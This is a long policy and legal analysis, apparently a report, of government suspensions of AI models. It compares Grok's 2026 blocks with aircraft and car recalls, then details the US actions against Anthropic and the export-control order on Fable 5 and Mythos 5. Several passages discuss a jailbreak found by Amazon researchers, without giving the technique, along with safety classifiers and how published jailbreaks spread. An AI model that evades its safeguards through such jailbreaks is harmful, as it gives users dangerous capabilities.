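Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, Malaysia blocked it the next day, and the Philippines soon followed. Before Malaysia's block, its communications regulator had sent two notices to X and xAI, and it complained that their replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse. People in these countries also lost Grok for writing and translation, though they could still use X.

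Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation over the images on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. On 16 January, California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop creating and distributing sexualised images of people without their consent. Neither action restricted other uses of Grok.

X first limited image generation through its Grok account to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool without changing the tool itself. On 14 January it announced that it would block all users, including subscribers, from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Malaysia restored access on 23 January. Indonesia did so on 1 February but warned that it could block Grok again. Journalists who tested Grok after the changes could still get some sexualised images, so the narrower remedy kept the useful functions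 available but did not fully remove the harmful one.

### The safety cases compared

| Case | Legal standard | Evidence in hand | Notice | What stayed in use | Time to return | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX, 2019 | Emergency related to air safety | Two crashes, possibly with a shared cause | None | Older 737s; repair and test flights | 20 months | New software, wiring changes, tests, pilot training |
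| 737-9 door plug, 2024 | Unsafe condition likely in the same design | One blowout | None | 737-9s without the plug; other 737s | Three weeks for the first aircraft | Inspection by an approved method; repairs |
| Tesla rolling stop, 2022 | Defect related to vehicle safety | The function's design; no known crash | Two meetings in the ten days before the decision | The cars and their other functions | No return | None: Tesla removed the function |
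| Cruise, 2023 | Vehicles unsafe for the public; unreasonable risk; misrepresentation | One accident and incomplete video | None | Tests with a safety driver; rival services | Driverless service never returned | Proof that Cruise had corrected the deficiencies |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Breach of data-protection law | A data leak; missing notices and age checks | None | ChatGPT in other countries | 29 days | Seven measures before the deadline, two later |
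| Grok in Malaysia and Indonesia, 2026 | National rules on unlawful online content | Sexualised images on public display | In Malaysia, two notices in the preceding days | X without Grok | 12 days in Malaysia, 22 in Indonesia | Safeguards against such images |

Regulators needed little evidence to act. One accident was enough in the door plug and Cruise cases, and Tesla's recall did not follow an accident. Regulators also usually acted without notice. Even so, the published orders gave the company or its customers a reason they could contest and some indication of how to get the product back, though California's was vague. The FAA wrote up its findings on the day it grounded the MAX, so the need for speed is a poor excuse for issuing an order without reasons.

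### Repairing an aircraft and restricting a model

Boeing could repair the MAX because engineers had located the fault. They changed how MCAS used its sensors without removing anything passengers wanted from the aircraft. A general AI model has no equivalent part to fix, and the ability to find software flaws helps both defenders and attackers. Developers therefore leave that ability in the network and put much of the restriction in safety classifiers.

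The MAX can therefore still land safely when a sensor disagreement switches MCAS off, but when a classifier misses a dangerous request, the user gets an answer from the underlying model without that protection.

Aviation rules also deal mainly with faults that occur by chance. The FAA requires an aircraft to survive any single failure, and any combination of failures that the manufacturer has not shown to be extremely improbable. People search for jailbreaks on purpose, and once somebody publishes one that works, others can repeat it, so a low failure rate in ordinary use is not much reassurance. No model resists every jailbreak, so a regulator that demanded complete resistance before a model could return would in effect ban it permanently.

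A weakness is easier to prove in a hosted model than in a fleet of aircraft. Airlines had to inspect every aircraft because the bolts might be loose on only some of them, but all Fable 5 customers use the same neural network and classifiers, so one reproducible jailbreak shows a weakness in the whole service. The jailbreak alone doesn't show how much harm the weakness allows, because that depends partly on what the same user can get from other models.

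Whether a suspension reduces risk also depends on what users switch to. Airlines could replace a grounded MAX with an older 737 that had no MCAS, but someone who loses access to Fable 5 may switch to a rival model with the same dangerous capability, leaving the risk about the same.

The Tesla, Cruise and Grok cases are closer to the problem of AI models than the Boeing cases are, because the authorities restricted a function or the conditions of use without expecting anyone to remove an ability from the underlying software. Such limits are imperfect, as Tesla's second recall and the later tests of Grok showed. A realistic condition for returning a suspended model would specify which requests it must refuse, how often it may fail to refuse them, and how much effort testers should put into getting round its safeguards. The developer would have to repeat the tests after significant updates.

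## February to 12 June 2026: from a ban on the company to an order against two models

The US government's first action against Anthropic in 2026 covered everything the company sold. On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also tried to cut the company off from military contractors. On 12 June, the Commerce Department issued an order against two of its models, and officials gave a different reason for it.

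### The dispute over military use

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years to build AI into its work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its public ones, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example. But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person deciding that it should.

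These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough to run such weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing laws do not address.

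Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to justify together, since one implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

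### What the ban covered

The government then took three steps:

- At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, Trump posted an instruction for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months for departments such as Hegseth's to phase it out.
- About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.
- In a letter dated 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which excluded it from supplying national security systems as a contractor or subcontractor.

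Hegseth's post was the broadest of the three steps. Read literally, it would have stopped a firm that sells boots to the army from using Claude to write its advertisements. The formal designation was much narrower, but none of the steps distinguished between models, so they covered Haiku, Anthropic's weakest tier, as well as its best model.

The Treasury and the State Department were among the agencies that began cutting off Claude within days. Several offices of the Commerce Department, which later issued the June order, removed Anthropic's products in early March.

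Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memo, warning that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain backdoors. The government retreated from this claim in court. It did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic can shut down models it hosts for the public, as it did in June.

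Michael's emails are also hard to reconcile with his memo. On the morning of 4 March, the day after the designation, he wrote to Amodei about new contract language and said "we are very close here".

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked all three steps on 26 March and gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company. Lin rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

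The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard the other case, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while the case continued, in an order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges were unwilling to manage military procurement during an active conflict to spare one company a "relatively contained risk of financial harm". On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

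The D.C. Circuit's decision depended on whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. The law that Lin applied concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or "subvert" a system. The 2018 law before the D.C. Circuit includes the word "manipulate", and the majority held that a company can manipulate a system without a bad motive. On this reading, Anthropic's conduct matters regardless of its motive, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade group that supported Anthropic in court. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude could be unreliable in military operations because of its restrictions and the unresolved contract.

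Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that Congress had passed the law to stop covert sabotage, and that a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions does not pose that risk. The neighbouring words in the definition, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", give her reading some support.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

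Lin's ruling was still in effect in late September, although Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government was expected to appeal. The ban is therefore partial. The Pentagon can exclude Claude under the 2018 law, but the ruling stops the agencies that acted on Trump's instruction from enforcing it.

### Mythos Preview, the executive order and the launch

The government still wanted Anthropic's newest model despite the dispute. On 7 April, the day before the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the announcement, and it later gave government partners access. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National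 Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos that month. NASA had cut off at least some of Anthropic's services weeks earlier.

Anthropic limited the April release, though no law required it to. Kahn (2026) recalled in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company had argued Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly.

On 2 June Trump issued an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

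Amodei wanted the government to have more power than that. In an essay published days before the June letter, he argued that it should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, as Rozenshtein noted. But Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the executive order. Fable 5 was available to the public, on condition that Anthropic could keep customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

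Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that administration officials later complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order. Anthropic did not wait for a full 30-day review, which would have lasted until 2 July if it had started on the day of the order. But the order set 30 days as a maximum and left participation to the developer, and Anthropic says it worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Officials may reasonably have hoped for more time, but it is hard to call a launch on 9 June a breach of a voluntary scheme.

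### From Amazon's warning to the letter

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak while testing Fable 5, and the company promptly told Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the jailbreak with White House officials during a call already scheduled about something else.

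Axios reports instead that Jassy called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to express his concerns. Axios and Fortune may be describing the same call, but Fortune's account makes the warning sound almost incidental, and its sources were people familiar with Amazon. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, a Reuters story carried by Arab News, describes Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns that week.

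According to Politico's account, as summarised by Digital Today, Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, national cyber director Sean Cairncross and others then held an emergency meeting. Officials tried to reach Amodei, who took the call about an hour and a quarter later. Three calls followed. The administration asked Anthropic to take both models down voluntarily, and Anthropic refused.

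On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its latest model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos because of a "national security threat". The caller gave no further details.

The Decoder instead places the 90 minutes after the formal order, which would mean the government gave Anthropic until about 6:50 p.m. to comply with an order that was already binding. If Axios' source is right, the deadline passed at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before Anthropic had a written order.

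The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic had shut the models down by 10 p.m.

### What the letter required

Lutnick's letter to Amodei, as NewsTimes quotes it, required an "individually-validated license" for any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the models. In export law, a re-export moves an item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes who uses it or what it is used for within a foreign country.

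The requirement applied to "any destination worldwide" and to any "foreign person" wherever located. Anthropic's public statement uses the term "foreign national", which includes lawful permanent residents of the United States. Export rules generally do not count those residents as foreign persons, so Anthropic may have described the order as slightly broader than it was.

In the letter, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, explained how to apply for a licence, and said the requirement would last until further notice. He gave no reason for the restrictions, so Anthropic could not tell from the letter what fix would satisfy the government. Aviation regulators had at least stated the suspected danger in their 2019 and 2024 orders.

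Anthropic treated the letter as covering only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Lutnick referred to "the Mythos or Fable models" without version numbers, which could also include Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced that access to all its other models would continue, which suggests that it did not read the letter that way. Its statement does not name Mythos Preview, however, so it is uncertain whether the organisations that had used that model since April could keep using it. The lower tiers clearly stayed available, including Opus 4.8, then the newest Opus model.

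### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

To obey the letter while keeping the models available to Americans, Anthropic would have had to check both its users' location and their legal status. The letter covered foreign persons inside the United States, such as a Canadian working in Chicago, and anyone at a foreign destination, including an American working in London. OpenAI had needed to check only location for its block in Italy.

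Business customers made the problem harder. A US company might have foreign employees or might have built Fable 5 into an app used worldwide, and Anthropic would have had to rely on such customers to check their own users. Anthropic faced a threat of criminal penalties and had only hours to act, so the safe choice was to switch the models off for everyone.

The government may have wanted that result. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials meant to block Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans, and used export controls because they knew Anthropic could comply only by shutting it down. The calls before the letter support this view. Officials had asked Anthropic to take the models down altogether, and no account of the calls mentions a request to exclude foreigners.

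One official also told Axios that the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which could happen within a few weeks. That reason applies to Americans and foreigners alike, so Transformer's explanation is more convincing than one based on nationality, although the letter did allow Anthropic to apply for licences.

### What Sacks and Anthropic say happened

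David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, gave the government's side in a post on X (Fortune, 2026). He wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that it had reluctantly imposed the export control after he refused. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

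Anthropic said the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of one narrow jailbreak. It did not think such a finding justified recalling a product, and it called the order a misunderstanding.

These accounts conflict less than they seem. Anthropic's complaint about verbal evidence concerns what the government gave it, but Amazon had already told the company about the jailbreak. By that evening Anthropic had also reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed was the basis for the order, so it had a fairly good idea of the problem. Nor did Anthropic deny in its statement that officials had asked it to withdraw Fable 5. It could have refused because it considered the flaw minor, and Sacks could have taken the refusal as a sign that it put sales ahead of safety.

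The main unresolved question is whether Anthropic also refused to fix the jailbreak. Sacks says officials offered the company the option of fixing it. Axios and Politico describe requests to take the models down, and Anthropic's statement does not mention a request for a fix. If officials did ask for one, it is also unclear how long they gave the company to make it.

Officials do not seem to have agreed on what should happen next either. Sacks hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable 5 could return as soon as possible. But the official who wanted the model locked down was waiting for the government to improve its own defences, which Anthropic could not do. A new classifier would have met Sacks's condition but not that official's.

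### What users lost

*Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*, a post on the small developer blog devtake, reported that developers' requests to Fable 5 now returned errors and advised them to switch to Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6. The disruption was probably limited, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and few businesses could have come to depend on it. Withdrawing a model after a year of use would do much more damage.

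The order, which officials defended as a cybersecurity measure, mainly deprived ordinary users of Fable 5's better performance on unrelated work. They lost little help with cybersecurity, because in Anthropic's own applications such requests to Fable 5 already went to Opus 4.8.

None of the remaining public tiers offered the cyber defenders who used Mythos 5 an equivalent to its unblocked cybersecurity skills. They may have been able to go back to Mythos Preview if the letter did not cover it. The Decoder reported that Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response an "own goal".

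Foreign staff at Anthropic lost access to their employer's best models, even for work on the jailbreak. Technical staff from the company met Commerce officials on 15 June, and the restriction would have made it harder for foreign colleagues to help them prepare. Kahn reported that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted the order would push many Chinese-born researchers at American AI companies to return to China. Marcus made the prediction within hours of the shutdown, and the 18-day suspension may have been too short to test it.

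Allied governments lost access too. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but after 12 June Anthropic needed a licence to let its foreign staff use the model. Even the encryption rules of 1996 had made an exception for Canada. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, found it absurd to keep Anthropic's best models from Britain while favouring exports of advanced chips to China.

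American agencies could legally have kept using the two models through staff who were US citizens, but they lost access in the general shutdown. The effect on each agency depended on what it used. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, ran on systems Anthropic cannot reach.

### Separating the two sets of losses

Many federal employees had already lost access to Claude in February or March. The Pentagon dispute caused that loss, even if they still had no access in June. The table separates the main effects.

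| | Measures of February and March | June order |
|---|---|---|
| Products affected | Everything Anthropic supplies | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| People affected | Federal agencies and military contractors | All users of the two models, in every country |
| Early disruption | Over 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts; one partner moved a Food and Drug Administration contract to a rival model | Software built on Fable 5 stopped working; defenders lost Mythos 5 |
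| Possible financial harm | Billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 | Less interest from investors in Anthropic's planned share sale |

Anthropic gave the estimate of billions to show the court that it needed protection. The estimate assumed that all the measures would take full effect and that Anthropic would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. Lin's injunction stopped the measures from taking full effect. Accounts differ on how much military business Anthropic lost. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company after the designation, but government lawyers told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended.

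The financial harm from the June order is even harder to measure. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public earlier that month, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Kahn thought investors might now doubt whether the company could stay at the forefront of AI if the government kept singling out its models. But investors also had reason to consider the February ban, so it would be hard to attribute any fall in demand for the shares to the June order alone.

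## Whether export law allowed the June order

Anthropic negotiated with the Commerce Department over the June order and did not challenge it in court, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes. Most of the arguments about whether the order was legal have therefore come from outside lawyers, members of Congress and one of Anthropic's customers.

The department needed a law that let it restrict these two models, and it had to show that export law covers AI models and that letting a foreigner use one counts as an export. Its case for restricting ordinary users' access was especially weak, because it had long told companies that using software over the internet is not an export.

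### The power over emerging technologies

In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two sources of authority: a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)) and section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations.

Section 4817 covers "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Congress plainly had is-informed letters in mind, since the section lets the Secretary impose interim controls by "informing a person that a license is required". The section requires a licence at least for countries under a US embargo but sets no maximum, so a worldwide requirement is possible. That is the best argument for the government's choice of this section.

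However, the power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". In the U.S. Code, *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817* sets up a regular process under that subsection in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies decide which technologies qualify. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread abroad. The process must include a notice and comment period.

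On a natural reading, the law requires the agencies to identify a technology before the Secretary controls it. An interim letter saves Commerce the time of writing a rule, but it does not replace the identification. The law firm Akin Gump read the law similarly when it was new, writing in *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) that it effectively required an "interagency, regular order process".

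Nobody can run a public consultation while a dangerous model is online, and the government could say so in its defense. But the agencies could have identified a category in advance, such as models that write working attack code, and reserved the letter for emergencies.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the June order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to sign off on is-informed letters. He may be right about the letters, but his answer does not address subsection (a), because identifying an emerging technology is a different process from reviewing a licence application.

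Commerce might still say that an earlier process had identified a category of AI that includes Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Neither Mayer Brown's nor Harvard Law Review's analysis of the letter mentions such a finding. If there was none, section 4817 gives the order little support.

The section also requires the Secretary to consider a technology's potential users, and which countries already face export restrictions, when deciding how strict a control should be. Lutnick would have had to explain why Canada needed the same control as China.

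### The power over military-intelligence uses

Section 744.22(b) lets BIS tell a company, without any earlier identification, that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lists these countries as Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus two groups that include Iran and North Korea.

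The rule defines these users narrowly, as the intelligence or reconnaissance organisations of a country's armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. BIS refers readers to a different section for other government intelligence agencies. Criminal hackers do not qualify, however much damage they could do with Fable 5.

Lutnick stated the conclusion that the rule requires. He warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story. But he gave no supporting facts and did not explain what a military intelligence service would do with the models.

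The government may have had some factual basis for the order. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) relays a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak that Amazon found. Semafor could not establish the basis for that suspicion. An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its talks with the company, which does not allow use of its products from China. A Chinese-linked group is also not necessarily part of an army.

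Mayer Brown's lawyers were more willing to accept the finding of risk because they thought public reports of the models' offensive abilities gave it a factual basis. But they objected to the order's reach, since they knew of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in every country.

The government's best answer is that the rule covers risks of "diversion", where an item goes to an innocent buyer and ends up with a hostile one. A GRU officer could open an account in the name of a Toronto design firm, and Anthropic might never know. A control limited to Russia and China would be easy to evade if anyone with an internet connection can reach the model.

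This argument has some force, but it applies too broadly. An officer who can pose as a Canadian could also pose as an American, and the order did not require a licence for Americans. If the chance of a false identity were enough to require a licence, BIS could use a rule about the intelligence branches of a few armies to control almost any online product, and the words "specific exports" would mean very little.

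The licensing policy is another sign of a poor fit. BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial, which makes sense for a sale that might reach the GRU. An application to let a Canadian hospital use Fable 5 would have faced the same presumption. Anthropic would also have had to include everything it knew about the military-intelligence use of the model, though it would have had nothing to report for nearly all of its customers.

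An official in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) had a different reason for the order, which was to keep the model locked down until the government had improved its own defences. That reason applies to attackers of every kind, including American ones, which suggests that officials picked section 744.22 because it was available rather than because it described their concern.

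### Whether a model is "technology"

Export law covers commodities, software and technology. The statute defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of another item, and the regulations use "required" instead of "necessary". A blueprint for a jet engine is a simple example.

Model weights fit this definition fairly well, because nobody can run a copy of Fable 5 without them. According to Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to the weights is probably a release of technology. Rozenshtein also considers weights the clearest fit for export controls.

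Lutnick's letter, however, controlled the models themselves. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated an AI model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Even the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered only weights. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, so its drafters would not have had chatbots in mind. Lutnick also did not identify the item that Fable 5 was supposedly necessary to develop, produce or use.

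The government could avoid this problem by calling the model software, because section 744.22(b) applies to any item under the export regulations, including software. But this would weaken another part of its case. Section 4817 covers only technology, and the rules for foreigners inside the United States are more lenient for software than for technology.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

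The letter covered exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of the models, as well as releases to foreign persons inside the United States. An export means sending or taking a model out of the country in any manner, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. A person typing a question into a website does not obviously fit any of these categories. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former senior policy adviser at Commerce, wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds' legal basis for ban on Anthropic's most powerful models*. (An API is the connection through which other companies' programs use a model.) If he is right, Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving all its customers and restricted only the foreign employees who handle the weights. Few companies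 would take that chance under a threat of criminal penalties, especially with only 90 minutes to comply, which is how long Commerce gave Anthropic according to HSF Kramer.

For foreigners inside the United States, the government depends on the deemed-export rule, which covers only releases of technology or source code. Such a release counts as an export to the country where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident.

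A release has to reveal something. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release and that theoretical or potential access is not a release. A Fable 5 user sees only the model's answers.

The regulations also exclude object code from deemed exports. A company can give a foreign employee in Chicago a finished program without a deemed-export licence, although it might need one to show that employee the source code. It would be odd for the law to be stricter about a user who receives no part of the program.

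The main obstacle to applying export law to users abroad is the Commerce Department's own advice. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued advisory opinions on cloud services in 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Mayer Brown, BIS has consistently held that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies across the industry relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website when the June order took effect.

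The government could reply that BIS was thinking of ordinary programs in those years, such as accounting software, which cannot write a cyberattack on request. This is a good reason to change the policy, but a weaker reason to treat it as already changed, especially through a private letter that gave other cloud companies no warning.

Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, gives a more sympathetic account in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export controls have always covered intangible technology, so if officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop the deemed export first and settle the technical merits later. Loveless finds that case persuasive, but it assumes there was a deemed export to stop, which is the point in dispute.

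#### Distillation

According to the Harvard Law Review, the government will probably argue that giving access to a model can count as release because access makes distillation possible. Anthropic would have difficulty dismissing this risk, since it has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract Claude's abilities by sending it large numbers of queries.

The comparison with object code again weakens the government's case. A skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly work backwards from object code to something like the source code, yet the regulations do not treat handing over object code as a deemed export. Distillation is also laborious, because it takes a very large number of questions. At most, the distillation argument would justify limits on bulk use, since a person who asks Fable 5 for help with a cover letter is not copying the model.

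#### Answers as exports

Rozenshtein offers the government a better theory, in which the controlled item is the model's answer rather than the model. If Fable 5 explains how to build a tool for attacking computer networks, and export rules cover that tool, the explanation may itself be "technology." The user clearly receives the explanation, so this theory doesn't require a strained reading of "release."

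The theory would justify a control on dangerous answers, which are a small part of what Fable 5 produces. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government has to argue that Anthropic's filters cannot reliably block those answers, so only a complete ban is safe. Rozenshtein points out that this turns a legal question into a factual one, on which the two sides disagree.

Lutnick did not rely on this theory in the letter. He named two models but did not mention individual answers or list any controlled items that those answers might help someone build. Harvard Law Review adds that answers nobody has yet requested are only potential, and BIS does not count potential access as release. The government might have won with a narrower order based on this theory.

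### The same request from three people

Suppose an American in Ohio, a Canadian working in Ohio on a temporary visa, and a Canadian in Toronto each ask Fable 5 to translate a hospital leaflet into French. The model runs on a server in Virginia. The next day, each uses a jailbreak to get the source code of a working attack on the hospital's network.

| | American in Ohio | Canadian in Ohio | Canadian in Toronto |
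|---|---|---|---|
| The June order, as Anthropic read it | No licence needed | Licence needed for a deemed export to Canada | Licence needed for an export to Canada |
| Main objection to that reading | None | The user received none of the model's technology or source code | The model stayed in Virginia, and BIS had not treated remote use as an export |
| If only answers count: the leaflet | No licence needed | No licence needed | No licence needed |
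| If only answers count: the attack code | No licence needed | Possibly a deemed export | Possibly an export |
| If Anthropic gave the person the weights | No licence needed | Probably a deemed export | An export |
| Access on the night of 12 June | None | None | None |

Export law treats Canada as the destination for both Canadians, and section 744.22 does not list Canada. To defend the licence requirement under that section, the government would have to say that their accounts carried an unacceptable risk of diversion to an intelligence service such as the GRU. If the Canadian in Ohio became a US permanent resident, the requirement would no longer apply, even though the request and the answer would be identical.

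The server's location could change the result. If one of Anthropic's cloud partners ran a copy of the model in a data centre in Frankfurt, someone would have had to send the weights to Germany, which is clearly an export. Commerce could have controlled that transfer without any new theory about prompts.

Of the three people, the American had the least legal connection to the order but still lost access, because Anthropic could not tell them apart. While the models were offline, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes the company was preparing to comply with the order in a less drastic way.

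### Other powers and the Remote Access Security Act

The government had alternatives, but none fit much better. The Treasury administers sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Its sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services, so the Treasury does not have to prove a release of technology. But IEEPA does not let the government restrict "informational materials", and the Treasury has no equivalent of the is-informed letter, according to Harvard Law Review. A related executive order on information technology was designed for imports and requires officials to decide which countries or people are foreign adversaries.

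The Export Control Reform Act also requires the President to control what Americans do in connection with foreign military intelligence services, as BIS noted when it wrote rules for this in 2021. That power covers activities as well as exports, so the government could perhaps have used it to forbid Anthropic from serving the GRU by any means, but it would not have justified cutting off everyone in Toronto.

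In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to items under its export controls. The bill was still pending when Commerce lifted the order at the end of June. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access, since the House would otherwise have had no need to pass it.

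This is useful evidence but not proof. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency arguably has, and a vote in one chamber in 2026 is a poor guide to what Congress meant in 2018. The bill is more useful for showing the authority the government was missing. Even under the bill, Commerce would have to show that the model is a controlled item.

Alex Mark and Aaron Scher, who favour government approval of powerful models, had already concluded in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that Congress would have to act first. They rely partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. A power to switch off a leading AI model worldwide is probably such a matter.

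### Published material

Export rules do not cover software that is already widely available to the public. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exception for Fable 5, because the model was open to the public before the order. Mythos 5 had far fewer users and could not easily qualify.

The exception weakens both sides' arguments. Anthropic's best argument on release is that users never receive the model, but if so, it is hard to claim that the company has published it. If the government argues that letting someone use Fable 5 releases the model to that person, then opening it to the public on 9 June looks very much like publication, and the exception would take the model outside the regulations.

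Section 4817 itself sets another limit by forbidding the Secretary from using the emerging-technology power on anything described in section 1702(b) of the same title, the part of IEEPA that protects informational materials. According to Harvard Law Review, the export regulations lack this protection. That is correct for the regulations in general, but Congress wrote the protection into section 4817, one of the two provisions that Lutnick cited.

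It is an open question whether a chatbot is informational material. Congress was protecting things like books and films, which have fixed contents, while Fable 5 generates new text for each user. Its answers are easier to classify as informational material than the model itself.

### Free speech

A First Amendment challenge would depend on what the order restricted. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms, which researchers discuss with one another, but not its weights. A model has no speech rights of its own, but the amendment probably also protects text that people use a model to produce, because the person is speaking with the help of a tool.

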